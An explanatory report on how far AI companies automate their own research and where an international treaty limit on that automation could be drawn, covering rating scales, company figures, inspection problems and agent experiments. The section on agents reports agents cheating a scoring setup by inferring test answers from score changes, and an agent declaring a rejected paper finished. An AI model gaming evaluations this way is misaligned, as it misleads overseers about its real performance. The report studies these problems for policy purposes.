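# Degrees of AI research automation and where a treaty limit could be drawn

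## The work of AI research, four degrees of automation, and what a treaty line must do

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. It ranges from a program that suggests the next line of code to a hypothetical system that runs a whole research laboratory. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already use their own models this way and aim to automate much more of their research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of such companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of this automation, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

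An international limit needs a treaty line, a point set in a binding agreement between states beyond which an activity is forbidden or triggers a duty. Where that line could go depends on what AI researchers do and how much of their work machines have taken over.

### One project from start to finish

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work that produces a better AI system: coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments, training and evaluating models, and choosing what to do next. A hypothetical but typical project shows how these tasks fit together.

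When a language model reads a long document, it compares every word with every other word in a step called attention. A document ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation at this step. A researcher suspects that the model could skip most of these comparisons and perform almost as well. Testing this idea would take people and chips that dozens of other ideas also need.

Somebody then writes the code. The existing training program assumes full comparison in many places, so the first version crashes, and the second runs but is slower than the original. Once the code works, the team trains small models of several sizes on the same text, a few with the change and a few without it, while someone watches for runs that fail. The team then analyzes the results. Suppose the new models use less compute and do about as well on average, but miss answers found in a single sentence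 of a long report. The cause could be a flaw in the idea or a bug in the code. The team studies the failures, forms a view about the cause and runs another round.

If the saving holds up as the models get bigger, the change may go into the large training run that produces the company's next flagship model and uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. People monitor that run, test the finished model and decide whether to release it. They also decide what to do next, such as continuing the work on attention or giving the chips to a different team.

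Published accounts describe much the same chain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work between research scientists, who mostly choose and interpret experiments, and research engineers, who mostly build and run them.

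The outer boundary of AI R&D is less settled. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips where this improves AI, while Owen leaves chip design out. Treaty drafters would have to choose between these definitions.

### Four degrees of automation

In **coding assistance**, AI writes or edits code that a person asked for and accepts piece by piece. The engineer on the attention project asks for a function that compares each word only with its 200 nearest neighbours, reads the result, corrects a line and pastes it in. People still choose the approach, judge the code and decide what to test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of its own progress, dates this way of working to roughly 2023 to 2025, when staff copied short snippets from a chatbot.

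**Automated engineering** means that AI carries a specified software job from request to working result with little help. An engineer might ask the AI to make the training code support a new attention pattern without losing speed or breaking the tests. The AI edits the files, runs them and repairs what fails. People choose the job and judge the result. In one case Anthropic reports, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crash to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

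**Automated experimentation** begins when AI designs, runs and interprets experiments on a question that people have set. The researcher asks, for example, how many comparisons a model can skip before it starts to miss facts, and sets a budget of chip time. The AI picks the model sizes, launches the runs, restarts any that crash, notices unusual failures on long reports, designs a follow-up experiment to explain them and writes up an answer. People decide which question deserves the budget and whether to believe the answer.

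OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have something close to this, an "automated research intern" that works on well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months involved at least one human intervention, so the system still needs a good deal of supervision. Even so, it is further along than practitioners expected. In 2024, all eight of Owen's interviewees thought automation over the next five years would centre on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

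With **automated research direction**, AI chooses the questions, divides computing power among them and decides what goes into the next model. No person assigns it the attention question. The AI reviews hundreds of results and decides whether to fund work on long documents or end the project. People's remaining role could range from an effective veto to formal approval of the AI's decisions.

Fortune (2026) similarly describes the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI wants by March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) states that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals.

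The boundaries between these degrees are blurry. Toner and colleagues use a slightly different scale, which rises from software and hardware engineering through experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. They warn that the levels overlap, since planning a large new software system can demand more skill than running a simple experiment. Ideation is hard to place because it can belong to more than one degree. An AI that thinks up the next test for a question it was given is still doing experimentation, while one that thinks up the question and gets the chips to pursue it is directing research. Finer scales exist, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates more than sixty research tasks one by one.

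### What "more automated" can mean

When a company reports that its research has become more automated, it may mean that AI does a larger share of the tasks, that AI works with less supervision, that the work goes faster, or that AI has gained authority to make decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics because no single metric covers the extent of automation and its effects on both the pace of AI progress and human oversight.

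Companies publish the share of tasks more readily than any other figure, and it depends heavily on what they count. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It later reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. The newspaper Mint explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Both figures can be right, since only the first is based on lines of code, while the second is a share of the work.

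Freedom from supervision concerns how often a person steps in and whether anyone has to. The intervention rate at OpenAI is one measure. Chan and colleagues suggest another, a permission list, which records the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including no approval.

Figures for speed are the most misleading. A productivity multiplier is how many times more work a researcher or team gets done with AI than without it. A progress multiplier is how many times faster AI improves with AI help than it would without. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks that figure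 was also somewhat high. In November METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes this finding.

The three figures for one company in one year, eight, four and two, measure different things. The last comes closest to what worries people, but it doesn't isolate AI's effect on progress, because Anthropic's computing power grew over the same period. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with "substantial uncertainty", and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Coding has sped up more than overall progress partly because the steps that stay slow hold back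 the rest, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Authority is the power to pick the questions, allocate the chips and approve the release. People can keep it even as AI takes over other research work. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, yet high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That small fraction is weaker evidence of human authority than it seems, since an important decision can fit in one sentence. Conversely, if people in a laboratory wrote all the code by hand but a model ranked the proposals and allocated the chips with nobody checking, the AI would be in charge of the research even though the share of automated tasks would be tiny. To detect such a shift, Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff on how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as setting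 the research agenda or deploying a model.

### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the political debate instead uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), which means AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation helping to build the next. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

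People who use the term today disagree about whether the process it describes can include humans. Anthropic uses it strictly, to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company writes. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that on a more grounded view a kind of RSI has gone on for years, because engineers use the last generation of models to write code for the next. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that each model is built by the one before it, but that people are still involved.

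OpenAI's usage is less clear. Its September post refers to "progress toward RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI" without defining any of them, and the programmer Willison (2026) remarked that the post doesn't even spell out the acronym. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* interprets the term loosely, as AI that helps to develop better AI while people set the priorities. Other writers have tried to sort the meanings into grades. *Iron Makes Iron* separates "weak" from "strong" recursion. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint by researchers in China that lays out five levels, from development led mostly by people to systems that improve the way they improve themselves.

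This is a serious problem for a treaty, because a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would outlaw what every leading laboratory does now if the term is read loosely, but nothing that any company has disclosed if it is read strictly. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three civil-society groups issued during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to limit RSI. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a reply by the Future of Life Institute's policy director to a joint statement by heads of state, called for limiting the use of RSI "immediately". That word makes most sense if companies are already using RSI, which points to the looser meaning.

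### Why some people want a limit and others doubt the danger

Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern. First, people would understand less of the research. Researchers already struggle to follow the output of current systems, and an automated laboratory would produce more output with less time to review each piece. Second, capabilities might improve faster than companies, governments or the public can respond. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company that slows down to check its AI's work risks falling behind one that doesn't. If each improvement also sped up the next, the change could be very abrupt and could happen inside a company before outsiders noticed.

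Doubters mostly question whether the acceleration will come. Toner and colleagues describe three ways it might not. Returns could shrink until progress levels off despite automation. Some steps might be hard to automate and limit the speed of all the others. Or each automated task might reveal a new one that only people can do, so that research speeds up but still depends on humans. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI repeatedly producing better AI by itself is "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

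This disagreement may not be resolved in time to be useful. Workshop participants could each explain away contrary evidence, since what one saw as a bottleneck another saw as a missing software tool. The Institute for Progress argues that this is a reason to settle thresholds early. People who disagree about whether AI research will ever run dangerously fast might still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic gives up little by accepting a limit on something he expects never to happen, provided that the limit restricts nothing else.

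### Five tests of a treaty line

Anthropic has said that it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. It notes that any credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A degree of automation could be the trigger, but whether it would work depends on five tests.

**Two states would read the line the same way.** Domestic law can use vague words because a court will eventually interpret them. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill of June 2026, would require reports on certain internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, and an American judge could settle what "materially" means. Rival governments may have no judge whom both accept, and each has a reason to read the word narrowly for itself and broadly for the other side. They would have much less to argue about if the limit were a count of arithmetic operations.

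**An inspector must be able to observe a breach.** Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that their inputs have many other uses. Automation is even harder to see from outside, because the same chips in the same building may be running experiments designed by a person or by an AI. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI does or the computing power used for AI-directed experiments. Authority is probably the hardest thing to inspect, because a manager who approves AI proposals without reading them leaves much the same log as one who reads every page.

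**The line is crossed before the harm occurs.** Some signs of automation arrive late. Toner and colleagues observe that a company might sideline its researchers well before its hiring figures change, and that evidence about the highest rungs of their ladder may appear only shortly before full automation. Faster research makes these delays more dangerous. If AI research ran at four times its old pace, a yearly inspection could miss what used to be four years of progress. The line therefore has to be set well short of the danger, and further short of it as research speeds up.

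**It leaves ordinary software work lawful.** The agent that rewrites training code at an AI company is often the same product that a bank uses to repair its payment system. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily, so a line drawn at coding assistance would cover a large part of the software industry. *Iron Makes Iron* favours laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns that alarm about recursive self-improvement (RSI) could lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the problem as how to distinguish routine AI development from RSI.

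**It cannot be escaped by relabelling work.** OpenAI's own data show how easily researchers can shift to work that a restriction doesn't cover. On 7 August 2026 the company found early signs that Astra, its most capable model at the time, might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that drop. The restriction applied to only one class of model, so researchers could use the chips for other work without cheating.

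A laboratory that wanted to cheat could also label an experiment as product testing or safety research. The safety label would be hard to dispute because, as OpenAI says, an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Drafters can close such gaps by broadening the definition of forbidden work, but each broader definition brings more of the bank's software under the treaty.

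## A scale that rates research tasks one by one

One way to define AI research without also covering the bank's software is to list its tasks and ask how much of each one AI does. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a first attempt at such a list, with a rating scale. Three months later Anthropic applied the scale to its own research, so we can examine how different treaty limits would apply to a real laboratory.

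### The task list

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks, and their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Its entry for computer research scientists is too coarse, because one of the tasks amounts to solving problems that involve computers, which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch therefore wrote its own list of tasks, covering only the leading AI companies. It drew on earlier studies and brainstorming, and asked readers to send corrections.

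The list divides more than sixty tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, starts from a finished test and the software around it and ends with a set of results. It covers monitoring training runs, keeping the chip clusters healthy and keeping the service that customers use stable. Keeping that service stable is ordinary commercial work for any company that hosts a chatbot, so a treaty that used the whole list would reach well beyond research.

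Epoch split a task in two whenever AI might take over the parts at very different times. It made finer divisions among tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how good AI is at these. It considered sorting tasks by stage of model development, but then a task like writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage.

### What the levels mean

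Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much it thinks current AI systems automate the task. At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 1, AI is occasionally useful for looking something up or polishing a write-up, but the same people do the work in the same way. The table gives Epoch's wording for the higher levels, with a hypothetical example of each for the same task, monitoring a training run.

| Level | AI's part | The person's part | Watching over a training run |
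|---|---|---|---|
| 2, assists | "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task" | "mostly drives and reviews everything" | An engineer sees the run fail and pastes the error message into a chatbot, which suggests a cause. |
| 3, collaborates | "large chunks under close human direction" | "still makes calls and stitches things together" | AI sorts the logs and drafts a repair. The engineer decides whether to rewind the run and puts the repair in place. |
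| 4, leads | "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy overnight. AI restarts it twice, and in the morning she reads the report and approves the repairs. |
| 5, autonomous | the whole task, "end to end" | "little or no" involvement | AI notices a fault, rewinds the run, changes a setting and carries on. Nobody looks. |

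This wording works for a research project but would cause trouble in a treaty. "Large chunks" of a task can also be "most of the task", and two managers could disagree about whether the same request is high-level or close direction.

The top level has a different problem, which is that two versions of it are already in use. Epoch's wording allows a little human involvement. In Mint's account of how Anthropic uses the scale, AI at level 5 identifies the problem, works out what to do about it, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use with no human involvement. Someone could argue that the cluster of crashing training jobs an engineer handed to Claude reaches level 5 under Epoch's wording, since the engineer did so little, but the case clearly falls short under the version Mint describes, because a person found the problem and handed it over.

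### Anthropic's figures for its own research

Anthropic published its results as a prototype "R&D Automation Index" in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post also covers how the company oversees its AI agents and divides its computing power.

Epoch's staff had used the scale to rate types of task, judging from outside what current systems can do. Anthropic had its own models use it to rate work done inside the company. Mint reports that Anthropic drew on internal records, including documents and Slack messages.

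The models rated 26% of the work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or higher, and none of the work measured reached level 5. So at least 64% was at exactly level 3, where AI does large pieces and a person directs it closely.

A person still has to approve work at level 4, but that approval may provide little oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition of "leads" doesn't require the person to understand what the AI did. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. If a supervisor approves everything without reading it, a job rated level 4 can in practice be level 5.

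An index built from written records could also overstate AI's share of the work, because it could miss some of the most important work that people do. An AI agent usually logs every step of a job, but two senior researchers who agree over lunch to drop a project may leave one line in a chat channel or nothing.

### Three lines, three verdicts

Suppose a treaty had banned AI research at or above some level on Epoch's scale, and an inspector had accepted Anthropic's figures for August 2026.

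A treaty limit at level 3 would have made more than 90% of Anthropic's research illegal. To comply, the company would have had to go back to using AI only to help with parts of tasks, with people reviewing everything. Few governments would sign a treaty that outlawed most of the research at one of their leading companies.

A treaty limit at level 4 would have made about a quarter of the company's work illegal, though in February almost all of its work would have complied.

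If the treaty limit had been set at level 5, an inspector checking only for that level would have found no violation at Anthropic in either month, even though the share of work that AI led grew more than 26-fold between the two.

Drafters could soften a line at level 4 by allowing a share of the work to cross it. Anthropic would have passed a 20% cap in February and failed it in August, but would have passed a 30% cap both times. We can't tell from the published figures which cap is better, because nobody has tied a particular share to a particular danger. Bodkin and colleagues raise this as a general problem with automation metrics, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its published figures would trigger a limit. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which one respondent said that the more concrete a red line gets,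 the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion.

The share can also change too quickly for annual inspections to track. An inspector who visited every February would have found a share near zero in 2026, and by the next visit it would have been above a quarter for months, unless it had fallen again. A cap on the share would require frequent measurement, and someone would have to decide how to count.

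### What counts as one unit of work

Any figure for AI's share of the work depends on how each job is weighted. Suppose the team on the attention project finishes ten jobs in a week. AI leads seven bug fixes that take an hour each. People lead the other three jobs, which take ten hours each: choosing the model sizes, working out why the new models miss isolated facts, and deciding whether to scale up. AI led 70% of the jobs, but those jobs took only 19% of the hours.

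Even hours are ambiguous. Claude spent about two hours on the crashing cluster, but Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days, which is eight to twelve times as long if a day is eight hours. Counting the hours actually spent would give AI's work less weight as AI got faster. A laboratory could then hand over more of its research to AI each year while AI's official share stayed flat.

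Tasks could also be weighted by the computing power they use. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, Anthropic's safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D but about 12% of the power used for AI-driven R&D. If that week was typical, safety research relied on AI-driven work about twice as heavily as the company's research did on average. A cap on AI-driven computing would then cut safety research by about twice the proportion that it cut the company's research overall, unless the drafters exempted safety work. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and it considers computing power an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on people.

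Splitting tasks has a similar effect. Suppose a treaty used a list of 60 equally weighted tasks and AI led 15 of them, or 25%. If the laboratory divided one of the tasks that people lead into five smaller ones, AI's share would fall to 15 out of 64, about 23%, even though nobody was working any differently. If it divided one of the AI-led tasks instead, the share would rise to about 30%. Epoch's own rule for splitting tasks requires a guess about when AI will be able to do each part, and rival governments could easily guess differently. They would have to negotiate every task on the list and write the list into the treaty itself.

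The list would also go out of date. Epoch gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key takeaways, which human researchers need but AI systems may not if they have other ways to share results. New tasks will appear as well. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, a team that used to run ten experiments a week might still run those ten while its agents run ninety small ones that nobody would have bothered with before. AI would then lead 90% of the experiments, although the people had given up none of their own. That share would be the same whether the extra experiments transformed the research or added very little to it.

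Epoch also concedes that future AI systems might make progress by methods that look nothing like today's human research, and that its list would miss those methods completely. This may be the worst of the gaps for a treaty, because the list would not cover the least familiar kind of automation.

### Who does the rating

The ratings also depend on judging whether AI led a job or only collaborated on it. Because so much of Anthropic's work is at level 3, small errors in that judgment matter a good deal. If the rating models had rated one in ten of the level 3 jobs as level 4 instead, the headline figure would have been about 32% rather than 26%.

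No law depended on the result in September 2026. A high figure supported the call that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that month to slow AI development, and it was also good advertising for Claude. Under a treaty cap, the company and its government would both want a low figure. They could choose a rating model, or word its instructions, so that borderline jobs counted as collaboration, and each judgement would look reasonable on its own.

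Anthropic acknowledges some of these difficulties, including the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to evaluate AI's work, according to BusinessToday. Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), lists two requirements for an outside check: a method that all companies share, and a test of the rating model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor figures like these with about the same access as its internal risk teams.

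A separate outside review of Anthropic shows that access only partly solves the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR examine sensitive internal data and interview staff, but then redacted most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster.

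That argument would be even stronger under a treaty, where the inspectors might report to a rival government. Seeing the evidence also doesn't settle the question. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain about it.

Perplexity would be easier to verify than a rating that depends on someone's judgement about who led, but it doesn't measure how automated the research is. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers use it to compare models. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since dropped below 0.8. Two governments that ran the same model on the same text in the same way should get the same number, though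 they would first have to agree on the text. Because perplexity measures the finished model, it would fall by the same amount whether people or AI had found the improvement. It could still support a limit on how capable models become.

### Shares of code

Companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues collect three such figures from 2026: 75% of new code at Google, 80% at OpenAI and more than 80% at Anthropic. By this measure, the three companies look similar and close to full automation.

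The three numbers are shares of different things. Google's covers code that AI generated and engineers approved across the whole company, including its search and advertising businesses. Anthropic's covers code merged into its own systems, and it far exceeds the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude led. Much of the other research was collaboration, in which Claude might write all the code while a person decided what to write and judged its quality.

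The share of code written by AI also reaches its maximum too early. It can rise only from 80% to 100%, and it could do so while people still make every important choice. A laboratory could then go from close human direction to none while the figure barely changed. Human effort may meanwhile shift to work that the figure doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has replaced writing it as the constraint at Anthropic. The figure also doesn't measure whether more code makes research faster.

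A limit on AI-written code would also affect far more than AI research. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for about 2.6 million public code submissions a week, or 4.5% of the total, on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.

### Where other scales put the break

Epoch's scale measures how much of any given task AI does. Work shifts from human-led to AI-led between levels 3 and 4, where the AI takes over most of the task and the person becomes a supervisor. Other scales place this shift elsewhere because they measure something different.

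The ladder from Toner and colleagues' workshop ranks the tasks themselves, from engineering up to strategy. AI could do every engineering task on its own and still be on the lower rungs. The natural break comes near the top, where AI moves from carrying out research plans to making them.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in October 2026, introduce a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement (RSI). They report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, which suggests a break close to the top as well. In Epoch's terms, these abilities would be high ratings on a few particular tasks, and an average over sixty tasks could easily hide them. The five levels in the Chinese preprint that Live Science described go further and end with systems that improve their own method of improvement. AI could reach level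 5 on every task in Epoch's list without doing that.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published another scale in July 2026, which Bodkin and colleagues describe. At his step 3, development is automated and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, the AI starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them, and people direct them by stating what they want. Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". His step 3 is much closer to Epoch's level 4 than to its level 3, so a treaty that referred to "level 3" would need to attach the full text of the scale it used.

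The rating of the crashing cluster case depends heavily on that choice. On Epoch's scale, AI led the job, since Claude did most of it from a brief request. Cherny's break depends on who starts the work, and an engineer started this job. By the standard of who sets the research agenda, the case barely counts as automation, because Claude repaired a fault and had no say in what the thousands of interrupted training jobs were for.

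## Agents given open research questions, and the gap between running experiments and choosing them

Several of these scales separate AI that carries out research plans from AI that makes them. A treaty limit there would work only if the two activities can be told apart in practice. In 2026 several groups gave AI agents real research problems, and their results are the best available evidence on how separate the two activities are.

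### Two unpublished papers and six days

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted questions whose answers no agent could look up, so they worked with researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, but had not yet made them public. The researchers wrote out a central question from each paper without hinting at a promising approach. An agent then had to answer it and write its own paper, which the original researchers graded as if reviewing it for a conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

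The first question was whether a chatbot's personality can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm for drops in accuracy that would not be set off by changes in the data that did not reduce accuracy.

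Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model credits, a separate budget for chips, a virtual computer with web access, and six days, including a 24-hour extension. Each could also start helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to grant the extension, and to ask for clearer writing.

The agents handled the rest of the engineering alone. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches.

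The agents' work went wrong when their early ideas ran into problems. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried one, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. A later test of a rival method overturned its main claim. The other agent tried six approaches in fourteen hours, rejected them all on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

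Neither agent started over, though the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the draft again. That reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less.

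The original researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders weren't neutral. They were coauthors of the study, they knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and the team published the expert reviews so that others could check them.

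A more serious worry is that better software around the model might have prevented the failures. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese repost of a news report from Nature, includes the view that tighter controls on the agent would fix some of them. The team had tried to rule this out by repeating the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did better at finding a real-world dataset, but repeated most of the other failures. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits what it can do in frontier AI research.

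### Where agents did well

Agents look far more capable in Anthropic's own experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. They scored each method from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000.

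The comparison was uneven because the people tuned old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had foreseen. For example, an agent could change its answer to one test question and learn the right answer from whether the score went up. The team's headline result came from the dataset where cheating was hardest. But when the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

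In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) closed some of these loopholes. They chose ten known faults of language models, such as flattering users or making unsupported claims, and assigned five agents to each. An agent proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The team hid one test per fault from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten.

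For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct contest. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven faults, where no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

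PostTrainBench gives a longer record. The agent gets a small raw language model, one chip and ten hours, and has to turn the model into something that does well on standard tests. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page explains that the agent picks its own data and training method and that no person may help. Companies' official versions of the same small models average 51.1%. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, lists the agents' scores:

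| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best in March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 inside Locus | 44.7% |

Locus, research software from the startup Intology, raised Opus 5's score by more than ten points without changing the model. This lends some support to those who blame the shadow agents' failures on the software around the model. Clark co-founded Anthropic and Intology sells automated research, so both have an interest in the result, but Intology reports that the benchmark's creators verified it.

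An average of this kind hides large differences between tests. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that, for one of the small models, GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one at calling software functions, 93.5 to 84, but lost 49.2 to 13.6 on ArenaHard, which tests answers to open-ended requests.

The last of these experiments comes closest to testing judgement. Anthropic looked through its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026 and picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 won 64%.

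People had chosen badly at those moments. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If the newest model wins 64% of the time when researchers chose badly and 20% when they chose well, it would win more than half of all such decisions only if researchers chose badly in over two-thirds of them. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so we can't know whether they would have worked. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because the moments and the method stayed the same.

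### Who was in charge

These projects gave the agents different amounts of freedom, and their headline results don't show how much.

| Project | Who set the question | Who set the measure of success | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | The original papers' authors | The same authors, as reviewers | The agent, by declaring the paper finished, and the team |
| Training with a weak supervisor | Researchers, who also suggested broad directions | Researchers | Researchers, who ran the agents from a dashboard |
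| Ten known faults | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, through a 48-hour limit. A Claude monitor could also block any single method |
| Next-step test | Researchers, in their ordinary work | Anthropic, with a Claude model as judge | Nobody needed to, since the models only made suggestions |
| PostTrainBench | The benchmark's designers | The designers | The designers, through a ten-hour limit, and the agent, by finishing early |

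People set the research question in all five projects, so none of them tested automated research direction. Even with the question given, the shadow agents failed at deciding which experiments it needed and when to give up on an approach.

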